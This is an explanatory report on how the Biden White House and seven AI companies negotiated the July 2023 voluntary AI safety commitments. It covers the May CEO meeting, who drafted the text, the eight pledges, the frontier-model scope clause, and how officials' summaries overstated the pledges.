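# How the White House voluntary AI commitments were negotiated, May to July 2023

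## Why did the White House call in AI company chiefs on 4 May 2023, and what did it ask of them?

In July 2023 the Biden White House published eight voluntary commitments on AI safety, security and trustworthiness. Seven companies agreed to them: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed an amended version on 12 September, which the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). No regulator enforces the pledges, and NPR's reporter found no exact outline of how the White House would hold a company to them, as reported in Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023).

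This report calls the 21 July document the July text and the amended version the September text. Each has a scope clause, a sentence that defines which AI models the model-specific pledges cover. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Its weights are the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone who has them can run it. Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or cause harm. Watermarking and provenance refer to marks or records that show that AI made a piece of content or where the content came from.

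The public record of the talks starts on 4 May 2023, when Vice President Kamala Harris met with the chief executives of four AI companies at the White House.

### The situation that spring

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. In *White House pushes tech CEOs to limit risks of AI*, the New York Times reporter McCabe described how large technology companies rushed to build chatbots into their products and venture capitalists put billions of dollars into start-ups.

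The administration had already published two documents on AI, both of which the trade publication MeriTalk described as voluntary collections of recommendations and best practices. In October 2022 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, 73 pages of guidance on how automated systems should protect people's data, avoid discriminating against them and explain decisions to them. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, published its AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for organisations that build or use AI. Several people who had advised the White House told CNN's Diamond, in *From ChatGPT to executive orders*, that after the Blueprint came out they had worried the administration was paying too little attention to AI.

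The White House also could not count on Congress. Biden had asked for strict limits on the collection of personal data in his State of the Union address, and he was still asking when he announced the commitments in July (Biden, *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The country had almost no rules written specifically for AI, as Axios' *Biden races to come up with AI plan* (2023) noted on the morning of the meeting, while the European Union was well into drafting its AI Act. The administration did have existing law, which the Federal Trade Commission, the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division and two other agencies had jointly promised in late April to apply to AI.

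Arati Prabhakar, an applied physicist who had once run NIST and now directed OSTP, had the job of showing President Biden why AI was attracting so much attention. She opened ChatGPT on a laptop in the Oval Office. She told Steven Levy of WIRED, in an interview carried by the newsletter Ben's Bites, that her team picked a lawsuit between Delaware and New Jersey that Biden had recently joked about with Bruce Springsteen. They had the chatbot explain the case to a first grader, write a Supreme Court brief, and then turn the case into a Springsteen song. They also generated a picture of Biden's dog behind the presidential desk. Levy dated the demonstration to March and Diamond to early April, but both placed it after the ceremony at which Biden gave Springsteen a medal, so their dates probably differ by days or weeks.

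Prabhakar said the main change in Biden afterwards was his sense of urgency. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff for policy, later told the Associated Press that the president had been "as impressed and alarmed as anyone" (Fortune, 2023). In public Biden was more guarded. Meeting his science advisers in early April, he told technology companies to deal with the risks of their products (Miller, 2023, *Biden warns tech execs that they must ‘address the risks to society’*). Asked whether AI was dangerous, he answered, "It remains to be seen. It could be" (Biden, *Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers*).

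Officials told Diamond that they were troubled by Washington's failure to regulate social media companies early. Reed had met Tristan Harris, a former Google employee known for criticizing how those companies design their products. Jeff Zients, who became chief of staff in February, took the failure on social media as a reason to move quickly, saying "we cannot chase this technology" in Axios' *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* (2023). Several people familiar with the work credited him with the faster pace. From early spring, his office had senior officials meet about AI two or three times a week.

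A voluntary deal suited people who thought that way, because it needed no vote or rulemaking. Bloomberg Law's *AI Firms Plan New Privacy Commitments Soon, White House Says* (2023) attributed the voluntary effort partly to a fear that regulation would move too slowly. That report dates from June, when the commitments were already in preparation, so it is weaker evidence of what officials were thinking when they sent the invitations.

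### The morning's announcements and the DEF CON test

Hours before the chiefs arrived, the White House issued a fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023). Two of its three items were about what the government itself would do. The National Science Foundation would spend $140 million on seven new AI research institutes, bringing the total to 25, and the Office of Management and Budget would publish draft rules that summer for federal agencies' use of AI.

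The remaining item was a promise by Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI to let outsiders test their models in August at DEF CON, a large hacker convention in Las Vegas. Thousands of participants would probe the models on a platform built by Scale AI, to see how well the models followed the principles of the Blueprint and the NIST framework. The companies could then fix the problems the testers found. Only four of these companies were also among the seven that agreed to the July text.

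On a press call the evening before, a senior official said the idea came from cybersecurity, where red-teaming had a good record of finding weaknesses, and called the event the first public assessment of several large language models. According to the White House transcript, a reporter asked whether the testing would continue as products changed or happen only once. The official called it "an important first step" and did not elaborate. Heather Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology cautioned in *Vice President Kamala Harris is meeting with the chiefs of Google* (O'Brien and Boak, 2023) that a one-time event might be less thorough than a prolonged audit.

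The DEF CON agreement was much smaller than the July commitments, but it had the same form. Companies volunteered to do something, the White House announced it, and no law required it. The administration had therefore already used this method once by the time the chiefs met.

### In the Roosevelt Room

Prabhakar sent the invitations. Axios, which obtained the text, reported in *Top AI CEOs will meet at White House* (2023) that she proposed "a frank discussion" of the dangers officials and companies saw in current and upcoming AI, ways to reduce them, and how the two sides might work together. She also reminded the chiefs that Biden expected "companies like yours" to make sure products were safe before releasing them, according to Fox Business' *Google, Microsoft CEOs to talk AI with VP Harris*.

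Four chief executives came: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google and its parent company Alphabet. Across from them sat ten officials, with Harris in the chair. The White House named the other nine in its readout, the official summary it put out after the meeting:

- Gina Raimondo, Secretary of Commerce
- Arati Prabhakar, director of OSTP
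- Jeff Zients, chief of staff
- Bruce Reed, deputy chief of staff
- Mike Donilon, senior adviser to the president
- Jake Sullivan, national security adviser
- Susan Rice, domestic policy adviser
- Lael Brainard, director of the National Economic Council
- Stuart Delery, White House counsel

Two days earlier, Axios had published a list of expected officials that included all of them except Donilon. The group was very senior for a first conversation, and it covered security, economic and domestic policy, and science.

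The meeting began at 11:45 and lasted two hours by the account of Bose and Shepardson, in *Biden meets Microsoft, Google CEOs on AI dangers*, for Reuters; McCabe wrote only that it ran for more than an hour. According to the readout, the discussion covered three areas:

- Transparency: companies needed to be more open about their AI systems with policymakers, the public and others.
- Evaluation: somebody had to be able to check that the systems were safe, secure and effective.
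- Security: the systems needed protection against malicious actors and attacks.

The three areas that the White House singled out covered only some of its concerns. The same readout also named risks to civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values, and on the press call the official had mentioned biased housing and hiring decisions and real-time surveillance. Those subjects may well have come up at the meeting, but the three areas were ones where a developer could act on its own systems without waiting for anyone else.

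Biden joined the meeting briefly and told the chiefs that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger". He said he hoped they could "educate us" on what was most needed to protect society as well as to advance the technology. The White House later posted a video of his visit, according to The Ghana Report's *White House tells tech CEOs they have ‘moral duty’ on AI*.

Harris (2023) was sterner in her *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs*. She wrote that companies had an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" for the safety and security of their products and had to obey existing law. She added that she and Biden were open to new regulation and would support new legislation.

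The chiefs said little about the meeting. Pichai answered "yes" when reporters asked whether it had been productive, and Nadella ignored their questions, according to Fox News' *Tech companies silent on details of AI meeting with Biden*. Altman, the most forthcoming, said that on regulation the executives were "surprisingly on the same page on what needs to happen", according to Silicon UK's *Biden Meets With Google, Microsoft Bosses Over AI*, but he did not say what needed to happen.

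### Who was missing

Meta's absence drew immediate notice. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said "AI" more than 20 times while opening an earnings call the week before. An administration official told CNN that the meeting was for "companies currently leading in the space", especially those with consumer products (Mollman, 2023, *The White House on why Mark Zuckerberg wasn’t invited*). This explanation is plausible for Meta, whose technology chief was saying that it would commercialise its generative AI by December, so it had little on the market yet. It fits Anthropic less well, since Anthropic was invited but had no consumer product anywhere near the scale of ChatGPT. Eleven weeks later, Meta was one of the seven companies that made the voluntary commitments, along with Amazon and Inflection, which had not been at the May meeting either.

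A more serious complaint, from people who study the harms of AI, was that the White House had left out ethics researchers, as Creative Collaboration's *President Biden meets with AI CEOs at the White House* (2023) reported. The critics included Timnit Gebru, who left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. According to IT World Canada's summary, the critics argued that the guests had helped cause the problems under discussion and that some of the companies had poor ethical records.

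Officials could partly answer this objection. On the press call, one said the administration was in constant contact with nonprofits and academics as well as companies. In June Biden met AI experts and academics in San Francisco to hear views from outside the industry, and the White House held listening sessions with civil rights and union leaders. Still, the participant list for 4 May contains only officials and chief executives, and it was the companies that went on to negotiate. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, made the same objection in July, telling NPR that corporate leaders belonged in the conversation but "they should not be leading the conversation".

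### Did the chiefs leave with a deadline?

The readout's only statement about next steps is that the chiefs "committed to continue engaging with the Administration". Politico Magazine later reported that the White House told them to come back in a month with ideas for rules, which is more specific but compatible with the readout. If Politico's account is right, the voluntary commitments began with a request that the companies propose their own obligations.

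The readout is good evidence of who attended and which topics the White House wanted the public to know about, but poor evidence that nobody made a request. Officials wrote it for publication the same afternoon, and they may not have wanted to publicise that they had asked the industry to suggest its own rules, especially when critics were already complaining about the guest list. The White House kept reporters out of the meeting, so Politico had to rely on what an attendee, or someone an attendee had briefed, chose to tell it afterwards. Its account can support the claim that an insider remembered an assignment, but it can't establish the exact wording or show that all four chiefs understood it as a deadline.

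Other evidence from the time suggests that the White House made some kind of request. A video shows Biden asking the chiefs what they thought was needed. Harris ended her statement by looking forward to "the follow through and follow up in the weeks to come". When a reporter on the press call asked whether the administration trusted the companies after the experience of social media, the official replied that many of them had spoken of their responsibilities and that the White House wanted to discuss "how they're going to fulfill those pledges". Axios reported that morning that officials had talked about involving the companies in policing themselves, although this was not on the day's agenda. The idea therefore predated the meeting, and somebody could easily have raised it there.

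The timing is also consistent with a one-month deadline. On 9 June, five weeks after the meeting, Zients said in a podcast interview that the leading companies were "stepping forward with commitments that we're working on right now", Bloomberg Law reported. But ordinary follow-up could have brought the companies to that point by then without a deadline. The White House almost certainly asked the chiefs for ideas, since Biden did so on camera, but Politico's account is the only source for the deadline.

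## Who drafted the pledges, and what did the companies contribute?

The most specific account of the drafting is one sentence in Politico Magazine's November 2023 profile of Bruce Reed, *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order*. According to the profile, Reed's office worked with the companies and "cobbled together a document laying out what the firms might agree to". Reed gave the magazine two interviews, so he is probably the source, although the wording is the reporter's. If this account is right, White House staff wrote the document, taking into account what the companies would accept.

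No draft of the pledges has become public. The only evidence of which side suggested which pledge comes from later remarks by officials and executives, and from a few documents dated June and July.

### Inside the White House

Jeff Zients ran the overall effort. On 20 June an official told The Hill that he was "overseeing a process to rapidly develop decisive actions" on AI, and the White House reprinted the quote the next day in its press roundup, *President Biden Convenes Leading AI Experts and Researchers* (2023). Biden and Zients had put Reed in charge of AI strategy. Because Reed was Zients's deputy, the "chief of staff's office" in the June news reports and "Reed's office" in the Politico profile may well have been the same few people.

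Reed had done similar work before. In 2018 he was advising Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns on children and technology, when Bob Hertzberg, a California state senator, asked him for help with a privacy bill. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had funded a privacy ballot initiative, and Hertzberg needed a bill that would satisfy him without leading technology companies to kill it. Reed worked out that Apple might be willing to negotiate. Hertzberg remembered finding him at a borrowed desk at three or four in the morning, going over the language. The bill passed, though privacy advocates called it far too weak and the industry called it overreaching. Reed said his time at Common Sense persuaded him that advocates and government could compel technology companies to write new rules for their own industry, which is close to what the White House attempted in 2023.

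He also chaired meetings on AI in the Roosevelt Room, scheduled three times a week. The regulars included Lael Brainard, Jake Sullivan, Arati Prabhakar and Shuwanza Goff, who handled relations with Congress, and Gina Raimondo sometimes took part. The profile describes the meetings as they were in the autumn, but they are probably the same series that Diamond reported in June. National security officials at the meetings worried about Chinese and Russian military uses of AI, while economic officials feared that a patchwork of foreign rules, some inspired by America's own, would stifle American companies.

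Prabhakar's part in the drafting is less clear. She had invited the four chiefs in May, and she went with Biden to San Francisco in June. In August a reporter asked her whether any of the commitments had been harder to get than others, and where the friction was. She answered, in the Associated Press' *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks* (2023), that the country was lucky to have so many of the leading companies, that market pressure limits how far any one of them can go, and that government had to do its own part. She did not name a pledge. She may have been hinting politely that the companies had refused some things, but her remark about the market could equally be a general argument for legislation.

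Ben Buchanan, a former Georgetown professor who worked on cybersecurity and AI, had been at the White House since 2021 and became special adviser on AI in June 2023, when the talks were already under way. A year later he briefly described the talks on the Washington AI Network podcast (2024). He said the administration had called in the chief executives to discuss why voluntary pledges were necessary. Officials and companies then developed the pledges together, by his account, and the companies returned with them in July. He did not describe his own role. His account gives the 4 May meeting a more specific purpose than officials did at the time, when they publicly described it as a discussion about risks and responsibilities. He may have been disclosing the real agenda, or knowing the outcome may have shaped his account.

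### May to July

Sometime after 4 May, the companies asked for another meeting, on cybersecurity threats and best practices, and the White House hosted it. The White House disclosed this in September without giving a date or a list of participants. This is the only step in the process that officials have publicly credited to the companies' initiative. Security was already one of the three topics the White House had identified in May, so both sides had reason to want the meeting.

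By 9 June Zients was saying that companies were coming forward with commitments. On 20 June a White House official announced that staff were "working on securing commitments from leading AI companies", according to MeriTalk. The same day a senior official told Diamond that the commitments were being "crafted in coordination with the White House" and that companies "like Google, Microsoft and OpenAI" would probably announce them by the following month, as they did.

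The official called them "privacy and safety commitments", and Bloomberg Law had also written about privacy commitments earlier in June. In the July text, however, privacy appears mainly in a pledge about research on AI's risks to society. Stronger privacy language may have dropped out during the last month of talks, or officials may have been loosely describing an unfinished document. Without a draft to check, it is impossible to tell which.

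In its press roundup of 21 June, the White House listed "securing independent commitments from leading AI developers" among things it had already done, a month before the seven companies publicly agreed to the July pledges. This most likely refers to the promise to take part in the DEF CON test, the only set of company commitments the administration had announced by then. The phrase is therefore not evidence that the July text was finished in June.

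Officials spent some of these weeks listening to people outside the industry. Biden met eight experts at a San Francisco hotel on 20 June:

- Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology
- Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media
- Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI
- Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford
- Fei-Fei Li, who co-directed Stanford's institute for human-centred AI
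- Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI
- Sal Khan, founder of the online school Khan Academy
- Jennifer Doudna, a chemist at Berkeley

Biden told his guests "I have a lot to learn" before reporters left the room (Biden, 2023, *Remarks in a Meeting With Business and Academic Leaders on Artificial Intelligence*). Several of them were well-known critics of large technology companies. Two also had ties to Reed, who had worked for Steyer's organisation and helped set up Harris's.

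In July Vice President Harris met leaders of consumer, labour and civil rights groups. The White House said the purpose was to discuss the risks of AI and reaffirm the administration's commitment to protecting people from harm and discrimination. Neither that description nor the official accounts of the San Francisco meeting suggest that the guests at either meeting saw a draft or were asked to comment on one. They could still have influenced the pledges through the officials who wrote them.

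The text was settled by about 19 July, the date on a paper in which Microsoft set out its own commitments. On 20 July an official, speaking anonymously, named all seven companies to reporters, according to Roll Call's *Companies have pledged safe AI development, White House says* (2023). Asked how much would change, an official said the commitments would "in some cases" alter what the companies were already doing, according to a paraphrase in FedScoop's *OpenAI, Meta and other tech firms sign onto White House AI commitments*.

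### The companies' versions

On 21 July the companies credited the White House. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called the commitments "crafted by the Biden-Harris administration" in *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI*, and praised Biden for "bringing the tech industry together to hammer out concrete steps". In *Moving AI governance forward*, OpenAI described a process "coordinated by the White House". Nick Clegg of Meta welcomed a "White House-led process" in a statement to FedScoop, and Google's Kent Walker called the day a milestone in bringing the industry together.

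These descriptions agree with Politico's, but they support it less than they seem to. A company gains more from accepting the government's terms than from writing its own, and the administration wanted the public to think it had secured something. Both sides would therefore have preferred to credit the government, even if the companies had supplied most of the sentences. "Coordinated" and "led" are also compatible with substantial drafting by the companies. Only Smith's "crafted" attributes the text to the government, and a few lines later he describes the industry as hammering out the steps.

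Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Inflection, claimed more influence than any of them. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours had asked him whether Inflection was speeding up a race that Suleyman himself called dangerous. Suleyman replied that being "at the table", as one of the seven companies at the White House, let Inflection "shape the distribution of outcomes" and put safety and ethics at the forefront of such discussions. He was defending his company, and he gave no example of a pledge that Inflection had proposed or changed.

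Inflection is the most surprising name on the list because it was so small. Suleyman, who had earlier co-founded the AI lab DeepMind, started it in 2022, and he told Wiblin that it had only 40 employees. But it had more than a billion dollars in investment and was building one of the world's largest supercomputers, which may explain why the White House wanted it. Nobody seems to have said publicly how Inflection, Amazon or Meta came to be included. The known record shows only that the three were absent on 4 May and on the list by 20 July.

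### Microsoft's paper of 19 July

A paper that Microsoft marked for public release (Microsoft, 2023) is the best documentary clue to what the companies contributed. It contains 14 commitments by Microsoft alone, many of which address the same subjects as the July text: tests by independent experts before release, labels on AI-generated images, protection for model weights, and published information on what a model can and cannot do.

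By 19 July Microsoft had almost certainly seen the final text or something close to it, and could have written its own list to match, so the overlap doesn't show that the White House borrowed from Microsoft. Smith presented the company's extra commitments as additions to the White House ones, and the July text expressly allows companies to make such additions.

In one item, Microsoft wrote that it, "together with Alphabet, Anthropic, and OpenAI", would work with the White House and federal agencies to find or create a forum. The forum would recommend standards for evaluating new safety and security problems and for reducing large-scale risks from AI. Outside parties would have to be able to check compliance independently, and the four companies would report their progress to the White House at the end of 2023.

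Those are the four companies whose chiefs met Harris on 4 May. The July text also mentions a forum, in the pledge on sharing information, but there all seven companies promise to establish or join one, and no report to the White House is due by the end of the year. One natural inference is that the four wrote a joint proposal in answer to the request they received in May, and that the White House added a looser version to the common text when the other three joined. But the four might equally have agreed on the forum late in the talks, as a side project that went further than the other three were willing to go. Either way, the paper is evidence that the original four negotiated something as a group, and it is the closest thing to a company proposal that anyone has published.

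Microsoft's list also includes items that match none of the eight pledges. The company said it would support a new regulator to license developers of highly capable models, a public national register of high-risk AI systems, and rules requiring AI providers to verify their customers' identities, as banks do. These are requests for legislation more than promises about conduct, and a voluntary agreement could not have created a regulator. Their omission therefore doesn't mean that another company vetoed them or that the White House rejected them.

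### Where some of the ideas came from

There is evidence that a few of the pledges had earlier sources. FedScoop reported that Anne Neuberger, the White House's chief cyber adviser, met executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies in April, before the chief executives came to Washington, and urged them to consider watermarking. The government had therefore raised watermarking at least three months before it became a pledge. At least one company was already building what the White House was asking for. Microsoft had co-founded an industry coalition on provenance standards and announced in May that it would label images from two of its products.

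Buchanan attributed another pledge to people outside the negotiations. He told the Washington AI Network that public reports on a model's abilities and limits, sometimes called model cards, were "a big idea that came out of civil society". Red-teaming came from cybersecurity, as officials had said in May. These origins are some evidence that the companies did not simply give the White House a list to endorse, but they don't establish who wrote the final text.

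### Obama's part

Former President Barack Obama also helped, though how much is uncertain. NBC News reported in November 2023 that he had advised the White House on AI at Biden's request. Aides to both men said he helped lay the groundwork for companies to agree to testing before release, according to The Daily Beast's summary of the NBC story, *Biden Reportedly Asked Obama to Help With AI Plan*. An Obama aide separately told Landers and Barr (2023), in *How Obama helped President Biden draft the AI executive order*, that Obama had met industry leaders and pressed them on bias and discrimination as well as national security, all of which the July text covers.

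The timing makes it unlikely that Obama helped draft the pledges. According to TheBlaze's *Biden enlisted Obama to help craft artificial intelligence strategy*, which summarised the NBC report, Biden and Obama discussed AI by phone in June, and Biden asked for his help after that. Zients was already talking about company commitments on 9 June. Most of what the aides described, including Obama's regular contact with Zients, Reed and Sullivan, concerned the executive order on AI that Biden signed in October. In his statement, Obama praised the administration for securing the commitments and claimed no share in them. He probably helped persuade executives, which may have mattered a good deal, but there's no sign that he worked on the text.

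### Twenty governments

The administration also consulted foreign governments, and in September the White House named 20 of them: the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands in Europe; Canada, Mexico, Brazil and Chile in the Americas; Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, the Philippines, Australia and New Zealand in Asia and the Pacific; and Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya and Nigeria. At least some of these conversations took place before the first announcement, since O'Brien and Miller reported in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* that officials were already mentioning them on 21 July. The list includes four members of the European Union but omits China and the Union itself, which was writing the most ambitious AI law anywhere.

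The White House did not explain what consultation involved. It could mean sending a foreign ministry the finished text a week ahead or asking for amendments. Biden had talked about AI with the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, by the time of the San Francisco trip, and Reuters expected him to raise it with Narendra Modi of India that week. These were conversations about AI in general, and no government is known to have changed a pledge.

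### The objection to a closed negotiation

Critics objected that companies with money at stake had helped write their own obligations in private. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory, told NPR that the conversation needed "other voices that don't have a profit motive". Victor Menaldo, a political economist at the University of Washington, was more worried about competition. He said in the same Michigan Public report that established firms can "game it to benefit them", while newcomers have no say.

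Menaldo's point is easier to test. Inflection, a newcomer with 40 employees, was one of the seven companies, but it was exceptionally rich, and none of the seven was poorly funded. An official told reporters on 20 July that other companies were welcome to join, but any that signed later would have had no part in writing the first version of the pledges.

Ajunwa's objection is harder to answer. The administration did meet critics of the industry, and Buchanan credited civil society with one of the ideas. But only the companies could prevent the announcement by refusing to sign. Some of them also had other access to the president. The day before the San Francisco meeting, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, hosted a fundraiser for Biden's re-election campaign (Boak, 2023, *Biden is calling in all the AI bigwigs*). Smith later named Scott as co-sponsor of Microsoft's responsible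 AI programme. There is no evidence that anyone discussed the commitments at the fundraiser, but an advocacy group would struggle to get that kind of access.

Officials mostly replied that the deal was a beginning. Zients called it "a good start, but it's just a start", and aides told Axios that they would hold the companies to account and not rely on self-regulation. According to Politico's profile, officials told critics who found the pledges toothless that this was what was possible in a month. That defence is a little generous to the White House. The announcement came eleven weeks after the meeting with the chief executives and six weeks after Zients's remark in June. The month must refer either to the time the companies had for their first proposals or to a shorter period of drafting. Even eleven weeks is quick by Washington standards, but it was long enough to show a draft to a few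 outside groups if officials had wanted to.

The White House's files could settle much of this, but they are closed for now. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can generally start requesting a former president's records five years after he leaves office, which for Biden means January 2030. The law also lets a president withhold some categories of records, including confidential advice between his advisers, for up to twelve years, so Reed's drafts might not appear until 2037. The companies presumably kept copies of what they sent and received, and could publish them at any time.

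## What did the seven companies agree to on 21 July, and what does the wording show?

Until those files open, the published wording is the best evidence of what the two sides settled on. Biden presented the commitments on Friday, 21 July 2023, in the Roosevelt Room, where four chief executives had met officials in May. He spoke for six minutes, according to the White House transcript. Most of the companies sent someone other than their chief executive. Of the four who came in May, only Dario Amodei of Anthropic was on the guest list in Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge*.

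The White House published two documents on 21 July. The fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), already named the 20 foreign governments that officials had consulted and mentioned the extra meeting on cybersecurity. The text of the commitments, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, opens with a page on the principles of safety, security and trust, then lists the eight pledges under those headings.

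### The eight pledges

Four of the pledges fit the areas the White House had singled out on 4 May (transparency, evaluation and security), and the rest were additions.

| Pledge | Area raised on 4 May | Limited by the scope clause? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Evaluation | Yes |
| 2. Sharing information | Added | No |
| 3. Protecting model weights | Security | Yes |
| 4. Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | Security | Yes |
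| 5. Marking AI-made audio and images | Added | Yes |
| 6. Public reports on models | Transparency | Yes |
| 7. Research on risks to society | Added | No |
| 8. AI for social problems | Added | No |

The sorting is a little rough. Sharing information with governments is a form of openness with policymakers, and a watermark is a form of transparency, though about a picture rather than the system that made it.

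Red-teaming got the most detailed treatment. The companies promised to develop a testing regime, with help from independent experts, for "all major public releases of new models within scope". They would pay particular attention to these questions:

- Does the model make it easier to obtain or use biological, chemical or radiological weapons?
- Can it help someone find or exploit software flaws?
- What can it do when connected to tools, including ones that control physical systems?
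- Can it copy itself?
- Does it cause social harms such as bias and discrimination?

Each company could still choose its experts, decide how much testing was enough and judge which releases were "major". The commitments did not require it to hold back a model that tested badly. The drafters also noted that hacking abilities could help defenders and "might be appropriate to include" in a system.

Under information sharing, the companies promised to set up or join a forum for common safety standards. The forum "can facilitate" exchanges about new capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. Because that wording permits these exchanges without requiring them, a company that joined a forum but told its rivals nothing would arguably have kept the pledge.

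The companies agreed to store unreleased model weights securely, limit access to staff who need it, and watch for insiders who might steal the weights. The insider programme only has to match the protection a company already gives its most valuable trade secrets, so a company with lax security could comply without improving it. The pledge covers theft and leaks, so a company could still publish its weights on purpose, as Meta was doing with its Llama models.

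The pledge on outside reporting covers unsafe behaviour as well as security holes. A company could meet it by offering prizes, running contests, or adding its AI systems to an existing programme that paid people for finding bugs. The companies set no minimum reward and did not promise to fix what people reported.

The pledge to mark AI-made content has the most exceptions. The companies agreed to develop watermarks, provenance records or both for audio and visual content, along with tools that let people check whether a given item came from a company's system. The marks would identify the service or model but need not identify the user. The pledge does not cover text, content that is easy to tell from reality, or the default voices of AI assistants. It applies only to systems introduced "after the watermarking system is developed", and the companies set no date for developing one.

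The pledge on public reports is fairly exact by comparison. For each significant new release in scope, a company would publish its safety evaluations and adversarial testing results, along with the model's important limitations and its effects on fairness and bias. The company could withhold findings on dangerous capabilities if it judged that disclosing them would be irresponsible.

The last two pledges are the loosest. The companies said they would prioritise research on societal risks, and committed "generally" to measures such as empowering their safety teams, advancing privacy and protecting children. Civil rights and privacy, which the White House had raised in May, ended up mostly as subjects for research. The final pledge promises more AI development without placing limits on anyone. In it, the companies agreed to support work on frontier AI for problems such as climate change and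 cancer, and to support training for students and workers.

### Which models were covered, and for how long

The scope clause limits five of the eight pledges to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It gives the example of models more powerful than any already released, and lists GPT-4, Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 among the released models.

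The clause therefore excluded every model the public could use that day. Biden said the companies would implement the commitments immediately, but the pledges required no red-teaming or reporting from a company until it had a model stronger than GPT-4. The pledge on weights could apply sooner, since it covered unreleased models and a company might already have been training a stronger one.

It is also unclear what "current" means. If it refers to July 2023, the pledges would cover more and more models as the industry passed GPT-4. If it refers to the time of each release, they would cover only models more powerful than any before them, and a company that stayed slightly behind the leader could keep releasing models without any of these duties. The drafters gave no test for "overall more powerful" either. In September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) switched to comparing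 a model with the best one from the company making the pledge.

There is a reasonable case for a narrow scope, because new and dangerous abilities are most likely to appear first in the strongest models, and a small developer with an ordinary chatbot is spared the burden. In *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien thought the focus on frontier models notable in itself. They described the announcement as one of the White House's most explicit calls for ways to manage such systems.

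The clause lists Claude 2 among "currently released models", and Anthropic released that model on 11 July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases upgraded Claude 2 AI chatbot with improved safety* (2023). Somebody therefore probably wrote or revised the sentence in the ten days before the announcement, although Anthropic could have told the White House the name in advance. The mention also dates only this sentence, which an aide could have updated after the pledges themselves were final.

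The list includes no models from Meta, Inflection or Microsoft, though Microsoft mostly relied on OpenAI's. Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July, so the drafters may have finished the sentence before then, or they may have thought Llama 2 too weak to mark the frontier. Weakness alone would not explain the omission, because the list includes Titan, which Amazon had so far offered only as a limited preview. Perhaps the companies suggested their own models, and Meta and Inflection suggested none. The omission has little practical effect, since the clause refers to "any" released model and the names are only examples.

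The companies "intend" the pledges to stay in effect until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" come into force. If Congress did nothing, the pledges would in principle continue indefinitely. But an intention is weaker than a promise, and the drafters did not say whose regulations would count or how much they would have to cover, so a company could argue that a fairly weak law had released it.

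### How the White House presented the pledges

The White House fact sheet told the public that the companies would test "their AI systems before their release". The red-teaming pledge does not contain the word "before", but the introduction to the July text refers to a duty to make products safe before the public gets them, and the reporting pledge mentions tests of a model's "fitness for deployment", so testing after release would clearly break the spirit of the deal. The phrase "their AI systems" is more misleading, because a reader would naturally take it to include systems already on sale.

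The Associated Press, at least, seems to have read it that way at first. O'Brien and Miller wrote in an early report that some commitments called for outside oversight of "commercial AI systems". The agency's later version, published in Macau Daily Times as *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards*, refers to "the next generation of AI systems", which fits the scope clause much better.

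Biden said the companies had an obligation to make the results of their assessments public. His statement was close to the reporting pledge but left out its exception for dangerous capabilities.

The difference is larger for watermarks. Biden spoke of "labeling content that has been altered or AI-generated", and the fact sheet likewise refers to AI-generated "content" in general. Axios therefore reported that the companies would mark text as well as images. The pledge covers neither text nor human-made content that someone has altered. Ee and O'Brien noticed that text was missing and pointed out that AI-written disinformation would remain a concern. They could not tell whether text was left out because it is technically difficult to watermark or because of some political obstacle.

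The fact sheet goes beyond the numbered pledges in two more places. In it, the companies agree that weights should be released "only when intended and when security risks are considered". They also commit to rolling out AI that mitigates bias, whereas in the July text they commit to prioritising research on bias.

The differences between the summary and the full text all make the deal sound broader than it was, and most people would have heard only the summary. But any summary loses qualifications, and the White House published the full text the same day, so there is no reason to suspect an attempt to hide them.

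### Was it the lowest common denominator?

The New York Times called the rules "largely the lowest common denominator" in a report that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser also ran as *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*. Experts said the commitments reflected the companies' existing practices. The report gave the example of cybersecurity, where the companies had not specified what they would do and had their own reasons to protect their intellectual property.

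There is considerable evidence that some companies were already doing much of what they pledged. In an update for Britain's AI Safety Summit that autumn, Microsoft said that its AI red team dated from 2018 and that a joint board with OpenAI, set up in 2021, reviewed the strongest models, including GPT-4, before release. *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines* judged every pledge except watermarking relatively easy to fulfil.

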